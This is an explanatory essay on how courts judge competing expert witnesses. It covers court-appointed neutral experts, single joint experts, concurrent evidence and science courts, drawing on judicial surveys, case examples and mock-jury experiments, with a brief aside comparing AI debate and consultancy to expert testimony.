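# Court-Appointed Experts, Concurrent Evidence and Science Courts: Procedures for Judging Experts Who Know More Than You

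## The problem of judging experts, and the procedures devised for it

Courts regularly have to settle questions from other disciplines, such as whether a chemical caused a cancer, why an engine caught fire or what a company was worth on a certain day. The tribunal (the judge, jury or panel that decides the disputed facts) seldom has any training in the relevant discipline, so the law lets expert witnesses offer opinions, which ordinary witnesses may not do. The practice goes back at least to 1345, when a court called surgeons to say whether a wound was fresh, according to *Using the "Hot Tub"* (Rares, 2017), an account by a judge of the Federal Court of Australia.

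In common-law countries such as England, Australia and the United States, the parties hire most of the experts who appear in court, and the tribunal often has to choose between two specialists who contradict each other. Judges and reformers have devised several procedures to make that choice easier. A court can appoint a neutral expert, hand part of the case to a special master, or take private advice from a technical advisor. It can also hear the opposing experts together, so that they answer one another directly. Some American scientists have proposed going further, with a "science court" in which scientists would rule on disputed facts.

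### Why a tribunal struggles to choose between experts

Learned Hand, later a celebrated American appeal judge, described the difficulty in a 1901 article quoted in *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence* (Hans and Saks, 2018). Jurors must decide between two statements that rest on experience "confessedly foreign in kind to their own", even though courts call experts only because jurors lack that experience.

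A tribunal that hears only one expert can defer, which hides the problem of judging expertise. When two experts disagree, it can assess their reasoning or the experts themselves. A careful layperson can notice that an expert has the facts of the case wrong or has contradicted an earlier report, but usually cannot tell whether an assumption that seems unusual is a mistake or standard practice in the field. Judging the experts themselves means relying on qualifications, fluency and apparent honesty, which both may well have. Saks (2023) calls falling back on credibility in this way "more of an illusion than a solution". Ribeiro, in *No Need to Toss a Coin*, reports a harsher view among sceptics, that non-experts can never justifiably decide which of two conflicting experts is right.

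In 1997 the Australian Institute of Judicial Administration sent a questionnaire to all 478 Australian judges, and 244 replied. *Australian Judicial Perspectives on Expert Evidence* (Freckelton, Reddy and Selby, 1999) reports that about 22% of respondents "often" had difficulty weighing one expert's opinion against another's, and a further 70% "occasionally" did. Asked for the cause, 55% cited views that could not be reconciled and 20% cited the complexity of the evidence. Freckelton and colleagues concluded that procedural reform and better training could do little about this. That may be too gloomy, since few respondents had ever tried appointing a neutral expert. Still, it is a useful warning that some disagreements between experts are real and will survive any procedure.

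### The ordinary method

Under the ordinary common-law method, each side looks for an expert whose opinion helps its case, pays the fee, and usually doesn't disclose which experts it consulted and rejected. The expert writes a report, and the party's lawyers often comment on a draft. In civil cases the parties generally exchange these reports before trial.

At trial, the party's own advocate questions the expert first, to set out the opinion and the grounds for it. This stage is called examination in chief, or direct examination in the United States. In some courts the written report now replaces most of it. The opposing advocate then cross-examines. A good cross-examiner attacks the facts the expert assumed, looks for evidence the expert ignored, and identifies where the expert strays outside his or her field. The first advocate may then ask further questions to repair any damage to the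 testimony. The other side's expert goes through the same stages later.

Finally, the tribunal decides whether to accept one expert, reject both, or use parts of each opinion. A judge sitting alone normally gives written reasons, but a jury usually gives only a verdict. This difference matters when comparing countries, because most Australian jurisdictions had followed England by the late 1980s and effectively abolished the civil jury (Edmond 2009, *Merton and the Hot Tub*). American courts kept it, and American judges also do more to exclude doubtful expert evidence before a jury can hear it.

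### The complaints against it

The oldest complaint about expert witnesses is that they are partisan. Sir George Jessel, a senior English judge of the 1870s, told of a litigant who approached 68 people before finding one who would support the case. Such a search can mislead a court even if every expert is honest. Suppose one specialist in twenty sincerely holds the view a litigant needs. A litigant who asks twenty at random has about a 64% chance of finding at least one who holds it, and asking 68 raises the chance to about 97%. The tribunal then hears one witness on each side and sees an even split, although the discipline is divided nineteen to one.

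Payment and habit add to the problem. Lord Woolf, who led the English civil justice reforms of the 1990s, complained of "hired guns". One Australian judge who answered the questionnaire was milder, describing many experts as "honest, but not necessarily objective". Experts who admit to reasonable doubt are also less attractive to the lawyers who hire them. In a survey of Dallas lawyers that Freckelton and colleagues reproduce, 34% named tentativeness among the "distressing" traits of an expert, while only 7% listed impartiality among the desirable ones.

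Judges also complained about how advocates question experts. Over a third of the Australian judges said that advocates "often" failed to put suitable questions in examination in chief, and about as many said that cross-examiners "often" failed to hold experts to account. They mostly blamed poor preparation. Skilled questioning can mislead too. Rares recounts how the English barrister Norman Birkett opened his cross-examination of an expert on a car fire by asking for the coefficient of expansion of brass. The witness could not cope, and his evidence collapsed. Yet brass is an alloy whose expansion depends on its proportions of copper and zinc, so a stronger witness might have replied that the question had no single answer. The exchange tested the witness's composure at least as much as the theory about the fire.

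Opposing experts may also testify days or weeks apart, with other evidence in between, and each speaks only in answer to an advocate's questions. Rares writes that when he was a barrister, the real dispute was often over the assumptions each side had given its expert, and nobody had asked either expert what would follow from the other's assumptions. Two experts who agree entirely about the science can therefore appear to disagree about it throughout a trial.

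### How much weight the 1999 survey can bear

When the questionnaire asked for the single most serious problem with expert evidence, 85 of the 244 judges (35%) chose bias on the part of the expert. The next most common answers were failure to prove the basis of an opinion and poor examination in chief (14% each), followed by poor cross-examination (11%) and difficult language (10%). Reformers have cited the figure for bias ever since. Rares pairs it with "another 35%" who, he says, named the presentation or testing of the expert as the worst problem. He got the second figure by adding the separate answers on examination in chief, cross-examination and language, which total 34.4%.

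One objection in Edmond's *Judging Surveys* (2005) is that such regrouping is easy. Combining the unproven bases with the two failures of questioning as "failure of advocacy" gives a total of 38.5%, which overtakes bias. Edmond also notes a tension in the judges' answers. About 88% of those who replied had met partisan experts, but when asked whether this was a significant problem for fact-finding in their own court, 52% said no and 47% said yes.

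His deeper objection is that the survey reports only what judges believe. If judges can recognise bias, he argues, they can allow for it, and it need not do much harm. If they cannot, there is no reason to trust their reports of how common it is. This dilemma is a little too neat, because a judge may catch the crude cases and miss the subtle ones, and would then be right that bias exists but unable to correct for all of it. But Edmond is right that nobody checked the judges' impressions against independent evidence. The survey is also old, and Martire (2016) writes that its findings "can no longer be considered current". It is decent evidence that judges found both partisanship and poor questioning troublesome, but it cannot establish which is worse or how many wrong decisions either one causes.

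### The case for the ordinary method

Defenders of the method start from the fact that honest experts disagree. Downes (2004), in *Concurrent Expert Evidence in the Administrative Appeals Tribunal*, writing as president of that Australian tribunal, doubted that many experts deliberately present opinions they cannot sustain. In his experience, parties usually agree where there are no legitimate competing views, so the disputes that reach a hearing tend to be live controversies. A court that appoints one neutral expert may pick someone who has already taken a side, and may never hear the other side put properly.

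Downes adds that experts have no particular training in deciding between rival views within their own discipline. Deciding between rival views is a judge's job, and judges come to the dispute with "no baggage". The opposing parties also have a strong incentive to look for mistakes, which a neutral expert with a reputation to protect and no client may lack. The United States Supreme Court relied on this in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), its leading decision on scientific evidence, when it called cross-examination, contrary evidence and careful jury instructions the "traditional and appropriate means of attacking shaky but admissible evidence".

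Some courts have further safeguards. Australian courts normally order the loser to pay the winner's costs, which makes it financially risky to rely on a fringe expert. Judges who sit alone get to know the experts who testify regularly and discount their evidence accordingly, but juries lack this experience.

The strength of these arguments depends on the advocates. Contradiction exposes errors only if both sides can afford a good expert and a lawyer who understands the subject, and the Australian judges' complaints about preparation suggest that this condition is often not met. Even so, 55% of those who answered thought the courtroom was an adequate place to test the reliability of expert theories, while 31% did not. The ordinary method has known faults, but the alternative procedures have faults too, so it is sensible to compare them.

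### The procedures side by side

The table gives the usual arrangement for each procedure. Details vary between courts, and the science court remains a proposal. A single joint expert is an expert whom both sides instruct together. English courts can order this arrangement.

| Procedure | Who chooses the expert | Who pays | Who asks the questions | Who decides | What goes on the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
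| Ordinary method | Each party | Each party, for its own expert | The advocates, and sometimes the judge | Judge or jury | Reports and oral evidence |
| Court-appointed expert (Rule 706 in US federal courts) | The court, often after hearing the parties' suggestions | Usually the parties, in shares that the court sets | Both sides' advocates and the court | Judge or jury | The expert's findings and any testimony |
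| Single joint expert | The parties together, or the court if they cannot agree | Both parties | The parties, mostly in writing | Usually a judge | One report, with written answers |
| Technical advisor | The judge | The court or the parties | The judge, in private | The judge | Often very little |
| Special master | The judge, after hearing the parties | Usually the parties | The master and the parties | Usually the judge, after reviewing the master's work | The master's report and the parties' objections |
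| Concurrent evidence | Each party | Each party, for its own expert | The judge, the advocates and the experts themselves | Usually a judge | Separate reports, a joint report and oral evidence |
| Science court | Each side of the controversy, for its own advocates | A public sponsor | The opposing scientists and the scientist-judges | The scientist-judges, on facts only | A public statement of the factual findings |

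Concurrent evidence changes who may question the experts but not how they are hired. Advocates still cross-examine a court-appointed expert, but neither side chooses the witness. A technical advisor differs from both because the parties may never learn what advice the judge received, in which case they cannot answer it.

### Debate and consultancy

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar problem when a person must check the work of a system that knows more than they do. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a less knowledgeable judge. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018) compares this to expert witnesses arguing before a jury. In consultancy, the method debate is compared with, one AI system argues for a single answer, right or wrong, and the judge questions it. This resembles a trial in which only one side has an expert. Unlike a court-appointed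 expert, the consultant has a side to defend.

### Influence and accuracy

It is easy to confuse an expert's influence, which is how often a tribunal's decisions follow the expert, with accuracy, which is how often the tribunal's decisions are right.

An expert's influence, measured by how often the tribunal follows the expert, does not determine how often the tribunal is right. Suppose a neutral expert answers a yes-or-no question in each of 100 cases and is right in 80, and the tribunal follows the expert in 90. If the expert was wrong in all ten cases where the tribunal disagreed, the tribunal is right in 90 cases. If the expert was right in all ten, the tribunal is right in only 70. If the expert is right in only 60 cases, a tribunal that follows the expert in 90 is right in 50 to 70.

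In the Australian survey, 52% of responding judges said clarity of explanation was the most persuasive factor in an expert's oral evidence, and 24% said impartiality. Clarity probably matters so much because judges must understand an opinion before using it, and must then write reasons. But a judge may find a clear but wrong explanation more persuasive than a correct one that is hard to follow. If clarity is only loosely related to correctness, a procedure that makes experts clearer will make them more influential but may do little for accuracy.

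Accuracy is much harder to study, because in most lawsuits nobody learns afterwards which expert was right. A researcher can count how often judges followed an expert, or ask judges whether they felt better informed, but cannot tell from either whether they decided correctly. Measuring accuracy requires cases in which someone already knows the answer.

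## Appointing a neutral expert

A US federal judge who cannot choose between the parties' experts, or who trusts neither, can appoint another one. Judges already had this power at common law, and *Rule 706* of the Federal Rules of Evidence, enacted in 1975 and reworded in 2011, sets out how to use it. The court may act at a party's request or on its own initiative. It must tell the expert what to do, and the expert must tell the parties what he or she finds. Either side may question the expert under oath before trial (a deposition) and cross-examine the expert at trial, and both may still call their own experts.

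The rule doesn't specify how a judge should find an expert, whether the expert must write a report, or whether the judge and expert may talk in private, so judges have had to improvise. The fullest account of what they did is Cecil and Willging's *Court-Appointed Experts* (1993), a study for the Federal Judicial Center, the research body of the federal courts.

### How often judges use the power

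The study began when a member of the Center's board asked why judges so rarely appointed experts. In January 1988 Cecil and Willging sent a one-page questionnaire to all 537 active federal trial judges, and 431 replied. Only 86 (20%) had ever appointed an expert under the rule, and 45 of those had done so only once. The judges gave their number of appointments as a range, so the total of about 225 is an estimate based on the midpoints. The researchers then interviewed 68 of the judges who had made appointments and 21 who never had.

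Of the 385 judges who answered a second question, 87% thought that appointed experts were likely to be helpful in at least some types of case, which was an easy claim to agree with. Another 46 judges skipped the question, nearly all of whom had never made an appointment, and counting them as unconvinced lowers the figure to 78%. The judges named patent cases most often, but these made up only 96 of the 9,263 civil cases that federal courts finished during or after trial in the year to June 1990.

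The interviewers asked 81 judges why appointments were so rare. A judge could give more than one reason.

| Reason for rarely appointing an expert | Judges (of 81) |
|---|---|
| Few cases need such unusual help | 50 |
| Respect for the adversarial system | 39 |
| Difficulty finding a suitable neutral person | 14 |
| Difficulty getting the expert paid | 14 |
| Noticing the need too late | 13 |
| Unfamiliarity with the procedure | 11 |

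The judges who gave the top two answers shared the view that producing evidence was the parties' job, and that a court should step in only after the parties had failed. "I was a litigator for thirty years," one explained. Judges who had appointed experts mostly agreed, and saw their own appointments as exceptions.

The kind of failure varied. Of the 45 judges with a single appointment, 27 described a case in which both sides had experts, and these experts often contradicted each other on almost everything. In another 13 cases, at least one side had no expert, usually because it couldn't afford one. When the two sides' experts conflict, a neutral expert helps the judge choose between them. When one side has no expert, the neutral expert may be the only person in court able to challenge the other side's science. Even skilled cross-examination by a poor litigant's lawyer, if there is one, can't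 fully replace that.

In one case, a neutral expert's main contribution was to get missing evidence collected. A judge had to decide whether a planned school for disabled children would stand on a seismic fault. Distinguished experts on both sides had, in his words, "become advocates". He could have ruled that the plaintiffs had failed to prove their case, but the defendants had refused the plaintiffs access for the tests that might have proved it. After trial, he reopened the case and appointed an expert, who recommended specific tests. These ruled out the danger, and the judge let construction go ahead.

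Newer figures are incomplete. Sidak (2013), in *Court-Appointed Neutral Economic Experts*, found only five publicly reported federal cases with a neutral economist up to March 2013, apart from Judge Richard Posner's patent cases and the review of a large antitrust settlement. But published decisions are a poor guide to the number of appointments. When Cecil and Willging searched them in 1988, they found 47 cases that involved or discussed an appointment at any length, while their survey implied 225 appointments. At that ratio, Sidak's five cases would represent about 25, which is still very few.

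### Noticing the need in time

Cecil and Willging could determine the timing of 52 appointments. Judges made 31 of them early, usually when the parties had finished exchanging evidence, and 21 immediately before or during trial. Seven of the late appointments were unavoidable, because the court had split the trial and needed an expert on damages only after finding the defendant liable. Most of the judges who made the other 14 wished they had appointed the expert sooner.

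All but one of the late appointments came in trials without a jury. In the exception, the court appointed a handwriting analyst it already knew for a simple task. Judges can adjourn a trial without a jury for weeks while an expert works, but they can hardly send a jury home for that long. So juries probably lose the help of a neutral expert in many cases because nobody saw the problem early enough.

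Judges have a reason to wait before appointing an expert, because most lawsuits settle and an early appointment can waste the expert's time and the parties' money. One judge who had never appointed an expert didn't want to "get all dressed up with no place to go". But waiting until settlement looks hopeless often means waiting until the eve of trial.

The best approach is to look for the problem early without committing to an appointment. One judge's standard order in patent cases requires the lead lawyers to meet at least ten days before the first planning conference and discuss whether an impartial expert would help. Cecil and Willging recommend that the experts also list what they agree on and what they dispute, so that the judge can see whether the disagreement is likely to persist. These steps take little effort and are useful even if the judge appoints nobody.

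Some judges use the prospect of an appointment as a threat. About a third of the judges who had made a single appointment had raised the possibility of one to push the parties towards settlement, and one said that he would "huff and puff" when their experts were too far apart. The committee that drafted the rule counted on this effect, writing that the possibility of an appointment must have a "sobering effect" on party experts. That may be true in the courtrooms of the few judges known to appoint experts, but the possibility probably had little effect elsewhere, since 80% of the judges had never made an appointment.

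### Choosing the person

The parties seldom suggest a neutral expert. The judge proposed the idea in 54 of 61 appointments, but the parties formally opposed it in only 16 of 68. The court may appoint someone the parties agree on or someone it chooses itself, as long as the person consents.

In 41 of 66 appointments the judge chose the expert without suggestions from the parties, and in 29 of those the judge relied on personal or professional contacts. Some judges appointed friends or former law clerks. One asked his wife, who worked in the field, to suggest names. Choosing this way is quick, and neither side can stall it. But a judge's acquaintances from years in legal practice may share the outlook of the judge's former clients, and the parties may suspect bias even where there is none. Cecil and Willging found no sign of harm, but their only evidence was what the judges told them.

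Nine judges asked medical schools, professional associations or similar bodies for names instead. This widens the search, though a medical association may not be a disinterested source of experts on medical negligence. In 18 appointments the judge picked from a list that one or more parties supplied. Judges usually ask each side for several names, then choose one that appears on both lists or let each side strike names from the other's. Lists give the parties less reason to complain later, but they take time and let a reluctant party obstruct the appointment. In five instances the judge found none of the proposed experts acceptable and had to search for one anyway.

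A party may also object to an expert on its own list. When New York's attorney general challenged Kraft's acquisition of Nabisco, the court appointed the economist Alfred Kahn, who was on the attorney general's list. Sidak reports that the court made the appointment over the attorney general's objection. The court found Kahn's evidence credible and ruled for Kraft.

Only six of 66 judges reported trouble finding a neutral expert who would serve. This figure understates the difficulty, because the sample left out judges who searched, gave up and appointed no one. One such judge found that every expert in the field had ties to government or industry, the two sides in the case.

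### Instructions and private conversations

The court can instruct the expert in writing, with a copy on file, or at a conference that the parties may attend. It mainly has to choose whether the expert should explain the subject or give an opinion on the dispute. One judge told a computer specialist to interpret the technical language and "not to decide the case". Another told an expert to say whether the device at issue infringed the patent.

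An expert who only explains the subject leaves the decision with the tribunal, which may still be unable to choose. An expert who answers the final question can remove that difficulty but may stray into law. In one patent case, the appointed expert testified that two machines worked in "functionally equivalent" ways. Patent law has its own doctrine of equivalents, and the appeal court had to point out that the witness was a technical expert who had not applied the legal test. A sensible middle course is to ask the appointed expert whether the parties' experts used sound methods and which of their assumptions cause the disagreement. Asking the parties to propose instructions also helps, since they know where the dispute lies.

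Private conversation between judge and expert is more contentious. Judicial ethics discourage judges from discussing the merits of a case privately with anyone, yet more than half of the judges who answered had spoken to their expert without the parties present. About half kept these conversations to practical matters such as the expert's availability, which are hard to avoid when recruiting someone. Others wanted the expert to teach them privately. One judge who had forbidden himself these conversations said he wouldn't appoint an expert again on those terms, because he had needed to learn "on a one-to-one basis".

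Some judges kept a record of each conversation with the expert and disclosed its contents so that the parties could respond. This preserves most of the benefit of the conversations, and the extra effort seems to be the only good argument against it. Technical advisors, who never testify, work under different rules.

The same question arises when an expert talks to one party alone, which about half of the judges allowed. A doctor normally has to examine a patient in private. Cecil and Willging thought other private meetings, such as those in which an expert asked one side to explain entries in its accounts, were merely convenient. They advised notifying the other side and letting it attend, or at least respond.

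### The report and the testimony

Most appointed experts wrote a report for the court and the parties. Three judges, who had each made several appointments, asked for a preliminary report first and let the expert revise it after reading the reports of the parties' experts. This is a good design because the judge gets an opinion that neither side has shaped, and then sees whether it survives their criticism. The parties took depositions in only about one case in four.

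Roughly half of the appointed experts testified in court, and only about a fifth of those appeared before a jury. The court or any party may call the expert. Jurors may think an expert called by the judge speaks for the judge, while an expert called by one side may seem like just another party expert. Cecil and Willging expected testimony at the start or end of a trial to have more influence than testimony in the middle, although it's often most logical to hear the neutral expert after both parties' experts.

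Judges sitting alone almost always questioned the expert. In six of the seven jury trials the interviewers examined, the judge left all the questions to the lawyers. The lawyers don't seem to have pressed very hard. Of twenty judges whose experts had testified, fifteen said there had been cross-examination, and none mentioned an expert being troubled by it. The experts may have been very good, or the lawyers may have been wary of attacking the court's own witness. If the lawyers were wary, the appointment weakened the main check on the expert's mistakes.

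### Telling the jury

The rule lets the court decide whether the jury should learn who appointed the expert. The jury learned this in six of the seven jury trials. In one of them, the side that the expert favoured called the witness "with great flourish", had the appointment order read aloud, and asked a series of questions about neutrality and pay.

The argument for telling jurors that the court appointed an expert is that they need to know who chose and paid a witness to judge the witness's credibility. They learn this about the parties' experts, so it would be odd to hide it about the neutral one. The argument against is that jurors may defer to the court's expert instead of thinking for themselves. The rule's drafters noted a complaint that such experts acquire an "aura of infallibility", and almost all the judges Cecil and Willging interviewed said the outcome was consistent with the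 appointed expert's view.

A court can tell the jury that it appointed the expert and add a warning. In *Monolithic Power v. O2 Micro* (2009), which Sidak describes, the trial judge told jurors that the expert was independent but that they should not give his opinion greater weight for that reason. The appeal court approved. One judge in the 1993 study preferred to let the favoured party call the expert and forbid the lawyers to mention the appointment. The jury would then see what looked like two experts hired by one side against one hired by the other, which is also misleading. The warning seems better, even though nobody can be sure that jurors obey it.

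### Paying the expert

Public funds cover the expert's fee in criminal cases and in civil cases over compensation for property the government has taken. In other civil cases, the parties pay in shares the court sets. Most judges split the fee equally and made the loser reimburse the winner at the end. One judge called it "a bitter pill" for a party to pay for testimony that damages its own case, and some parties refused to pay until the judge ordered them to.

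The arrangement works worst when one party is poor. The court may order the other party to pay everything, but judges were reluctant to do this unless the poor party's claim showed some merit or the richer party agreed. If the court instead waits for the loser to pay and only one side has money, the expert gets paid only if that side loses, which gives the expert a financial interest in the result.

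These are often the cases in which a neutral expert would help most. Four judges suggested a separate fund for them, and one proposed financing it with a one-dollar increase in court filing fees. In 1953, the federal judiciary's governing conference had rejected using public funds to pay for experts in civil cases. A small fund still looks like the most useful reform anyone in the study proposed.

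### Two appointments by Judge Posner

Sidak, an economist who runs a consulting firm, had two very different experiences with Posner, an appeal judge temporarily hearing patent trials in Chicago. Both appointments concerned damages.

Posner nominated Sidak in *Apple v. Motorola* in February 2012, more than thirteen months after the lawsuit began. Apple objected within three days. Sidak had published opinions on licensing patents needed for technical standards that conflicted with Apple's position, and he had written articles with Motorola's own expert. Posner replied that he was confident Sidak would be unbiased, but it was better to find someone else. He gave the parties' experts a week to nominate two candidates, and threatened to question them and the lawyers in court if they failed.

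Posner eventually got a neutral expert, but the expert never filed a report. In May, Posner held a *Daubert* hearing, at which a judge decides whether expert testimony is reliable enough to admit. The two sides' damages estimates differed by a factor of 140. Posner excluded both sides' damages evidence and dismissed the case.

Sidak blames the late nomination, which left the parties with fixed positions and strong reasons to obstruct. He has a point about timing, but the nominee's co-authorship with one side's expert would have been a fair objection at any stage. Posner also rejected both sides' evidence without a neutral report, so it's unclear how much the delay mattered.

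In *Brandeis University v. East Side Ovens*, Posner nominated Sidak early, and nobody objected. Under the written instructions of April 2012, Sidak was to be "beholden to neither party" and to analyse the damages Brandeis could claim if the jury found infringement. Posner would pass on material from the parties, and Sidak could ask them for more and do his own research. He could talk to the parties' experts, with their lawyers present if they wished. Except about practical details, Posner would speak to him only with the lawyers present.

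The timetable required a "short written report" from Sidak by 1 January 2013, a deposition that month with Posner presiding, and testimony in March. Posner planned to introduce Sidak to the jury as the court's choice. Sidak would then explain his opinion in simple language before the parties cross-examined him. Each side would pay half of his hourly fees. The instructions at first barred *Daubert* challenges to Sidak, but two weeks later Posner changed them to let the parties attack the report as unreliable and the defendants ask for a longer deposition.

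Sidak worked for about a month with a team of economists. They checked the report of the plaintiff's expert and the two rebuttals from the remaining defendants, and ran a statistical analysis that none of those experts had attempted. Sidak's report came to 120 double-spaced pages. Posner's instructions had not said whether it should address the admissibility of the other experts' evidence. Sidak guessed that this might be useful, wrote parts of the report with admissibility in mind, and filed it before the *Daubert* hearing. Posner's ruling did not mention the report, and Sidak doesn't know whether Posner used it. He now recommends that judges define at the outset the expert's role in the hearing.

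He also argues that the benefits of neutral economists "would surely exceed the costs". He estimates that a neutral report should cost less than any of the parties' reports, and no more than 10% of what the parties spend on outside law firms. He gives no data for these expectations, and he sells expert testimony for a living. His own example gives the estimate little support, since he describes his report for Posner as comparable in size and scope to one he would write for a party. A neutral expert may plausibly bring the two sides' figures closer together, but testing this would require settlement data from comparable cases with and without one.

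### England and Germany

In American courts, the parties keep their own experts when the court appoints one, so the court may hear three. The English single joint expert replaces the opposing experts on an issue. Each side may send the expert instructions, with a copy to the other side, and may later put written questions to clarify the report.

This is cheaper than the American procedure and suits a routine question such as the value of a house. But mistakes are more likely to go unnoticed, because neither side may have an expert of its own to read the report critically. In *Daniels v Walker* (2000), the English Court of Appeal held that a party with good reason to be dissatisfied with a joint report may be allowed to instruct its own expert. If that happens, the parties lose much of the saving.

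German civil courts normally obtain expert evidence by appointing an expert themselves. The court selects the expert, frames the questions and usually receives a written report. It can summon the expert to explain the report, and the parties may ask questions. The parties may also hire private experts, but a private report generally counts as part of a party's argument.

Several of the American difficulties shrink under this system. The judge is responsible for gathering expert evidence and so is less likely to discover just before trial that an expert is needed. There is no civil jury that the expert might impress too much, and the expert's fee forms part of the court costs. Choosing the expert is still difficult. Cecil and Willging cite a 1985 comparison by the legal scholar John Langbein as evidence that German judges, too, often found experts through informal recommendations. A poor choice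 may also do more harm there, since the court's expert starts with a higher standing than any expert a party can hire.

Judges who have the power to appoint experts do not always use it. The European Union's courts can appoint experts, but Sidak cites a 2008 count of only 25 cases in which they had done so. He suggests that they rarely do so in competition law partly because they mostly review decisions for which the European Commission has already done its own economic analysis. German judges routinely appoint experts because they are responsible for obtaining the evidence, a responsibility that most of the American judges in the 1993 study thought belonged to others.

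## How much a neutral expert sways judges and juries

Opponents of court-appointed experts fear that judges and juries will adopt whatever the expert says, so that the expert in effect decides the case. Some researchers have questioned judges, or read their judgments, to find out how often real cases ended as the neutral expert advised. Others have shown staged trials to mock jurors and varied who chose the expert. In real cases tribunals nearly always agree with the neutral expert, but the experimental results are more mixed.

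### What American judges reported

In the interviews described above, Cecil and Willging asked judges whether the outcome on the disputed issue was consistent with the appointed expert's advice or testimony, and 58 judges answered.

| Outcome on the disputed issue | Judges (of 58) |
|---|---|
| Consistent with the expert, and the judge mentioned no other factor | 30 |
| Consistent with the expert, but the judge said other factors mattered too | 21 |
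| The judge combined the expert's information with other information | 3 |
| The expert explained the subject and gave no advice | 2 |
| Not consistent with the expert | 2 |

Both exceptions came in trials without a jury, and neither judge rejected the expert's science. One made an independent decision about the right remedy, and the other ruled that the plaintiff had not met the legal burden of proof.

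The 21 judges in the second row mentioned other factors without being asked, so the true number may be higher. Seven of their cases settled after the expert had reported or testified. In the other 14, the judges used the expert's work as background for weighing the parties' evidence. For example, one expert drafted a plan for restructuring a bankrupt business, and the judge adopted it only after the parties had changed and added to it. Sometimes the appointed expert confirmed the opinion of a party's expert whom the judge had doubted.

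Cecil and Willging also collected a dozen jury cases and asked the judges whether the appointed expert had seemed to overwhelm the parties' experts. Two judges were unsure, and a third recalled a jury that had awarded a sum between the appointed expert's figure and one party's. The other judges said the appointed expert had dominated, or at least carried the most weight. In one case, an appointed physician examined each of a large group of workers claiming damages over their working conditions. The jury followed the physician on every worker, sometimes finding for the plaintiff and sometimes for the defendant.

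Later accounts have exaggerated these numbers. Only 51 outcomes matched the expert's advice, and only seven of those came from jury trials, but Timmerbeil (2003), in *The Role of Expert Witnesses in German and U.S. Civil Litigation*, writes that juries followed the court's expert in 56 of 58 cases.

### Judge Rubin's asbestos trials

The best-known series of comparable jury trials comes from Carl Rubin, a federal trial judge. When the two sides' doctors contradicted each other about whether a plaintiff had an asbestos-related disease, Rubin routinely appointed a medical expert before trial. He called the expert himself and asked how the expert had prepared, whether the expert had an opinion on the disease, and what that opinion was. The side hurt by the answer could then cross-examine the expert.

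According to a 1991 article that Rubin co-wrote and that Cecil and Willging cite, the jury agreed with the court's expert in 13 of 16 cases (81%). But a jury and an expert can often agree without the expert influencing the jury. Suppose the expert found no disease in 80% of cases, and juries that had never heard the expert would also have found none in 80%, for unrelated reasons. The expert and the juries would agree in 68% of cases, or about 11 of 16. We can't tell how many of the 13 verdicts the expert changed without knowing what juries decided in similar trials that had no court expert.

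Stanley Chesley, a Cincinnati litigator, gave a similar figure at a panel discussion published as *The use and misuse of expert evidence in the courts* (1993). He said a judge had used appointed experts to resolve many asbestos cases, and he thought juries had sided with them about nine times in ten. He called such an expert a "very heavy hammer". Chesley was speaking from memory and didn't name the judge, who may well have been Rubin, so his remark adds little evidence.

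Other panel members described effects that would not show up in a count of verdicts. Marilyn Patel, a federal judge, said that appointing an expert usually leads to a settlement. Samuel Gross, a law professor, described a death-penalty case in which he invited several eminent psychologists to sit in the courtroom while the other side's expert testified. The expert dropped claims he had made in earlier testimony, then made them again in later cases when the psychologists were absent. If that is typical, a neutral expert may improve the evidence simply because the other experts care what that person thinks.

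### Why agreement doesn't prove deference

A high rate of agreement between courts and their experts can come from the mix of cases. *Divergent interpretations of child abuse in legal judgments*, a 2024 analysis of 30 judgments, compares the verdicts with the medical opinions on record. Court-appointed physicians gave an opinion in 16 of the cases and saw abuse in all 16. The courts convicted in 13 of them, the same 81% as in Rubin's trials. But the courts also convicted in all 14 cases without an opinion from a court-appointed physician, so the agreement mostly reflects the courts' high conviction rate.

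American judges mostly appoint experts when the parties' evidence is missing or deadlocked. In 18 of 36 cases, judges who had made a single appointment told Cecil and Willging that one or both parties had failed to present credible expert evidence, so the appointed expert may have been the only believable witness on the point. In a deadlock, almost any new evidence would have decided the issue.

A judge can give a neutral expert the same weight in two cases and follow the expert in only one of them. Suppose the judge knows that the expert is right four times in five. If the judge otherwise thinks the two possible answers are equally likely, the expert's opinion makes the odds 4 to 1 in favour of the expert's answer, so a sensible judge always follows it. If the other evidence already favours the plaintiff by 9 to 1 and the expert favours the defendant, the plaintiff's odds fall to 9 to 4,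 and a sensible judge still finds for the plaintiff.

Since American judges make most of their appointments in the first kind of case, 51 matching outcomes out of 58 are about what one would expect from judges who weighed the expert's opinion properly. Cecil and Willging make the same point, and add that a low rate of agreement would raise the question of why the judge had needed an expert. But the figure doesn't show that the judges did weigh the opinions properly. In an evenly balanced case, a judge should follow an expert who is right only three times in five just as often as one who is nearly always right. The rate of agreement is therefore very weak evidence of whether the expert deserved to be followed.

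### Experiments with mock jurors

In an experiment, the researcher decides which jurors hear a neutral expert, so the neutral expert doesn't appear only in the hardest cases. In *Of Juries and Court-Appointed Experts*, Brekke, Enko and colleagues (1991) showed 686 registered voters a videotaped re-enactment of a rape trial. Afterward, 540 of them deliberated as jurors, and the other 146 were alternates who did not.

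In an experiment by Brekke and colleagues, the expert testified about either rape trauma syndrome (a pattern of symptoms said to follow rape) or a polygraph test, and appeared as either an adversarial witness or a non-adversarial one appointed by the court. The testimony was either one-sided or balanced. These variations made eight versions of the trial, and another group saw a version with no expert.

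Jurors gave the court's expert no more weight than a party's expert. They also thought the trial was no less fair and the judge no less competent when the court had chosen the expert. However, among jurors who deliberated, whether the testimony was one-sided or balanced made less difference when it came from the neutral expert.

The first result counts against the idea that jurors are overly impressed by neutrality, and Cecil and Willging cited it as a reason not to overstate what judges had told them. But the experiment had nine versions, each with only about 76 participants if the groups were equal, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. The second result is more worrying, because an expert can have the same average influence as any other witness while jurors pay less attention to the quality of the testimony.

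Cooper and Hall (2000), in *Reaction of mock jurors to testimony of a court appointed expert*, used a set-up closer to the usual American appointment. Their mock jurors heard a civil case about a person hurt in a car accident. In some versions they heard only the two medical experts hired by the parties. In others they also heard a third, court-appointed expert who sided with either the plaintiff or the defendant. The plaintiff was always an individual, and the defendant was either an individual or a corporation.

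The jurors sided with the court's expert in every version except those in which the expert favoured a corporate defendant. Cooper and Hall attributed this to heuristic processing, which means relying on shortcuts such as a speaker's status instead of working through the argument. The exception shows that jurors can resist a neutral expert, but they may have done so without examining the evidence, by replacing their trust in the court's choice with another shortcut, such as sympathy for an injured person facing a company.

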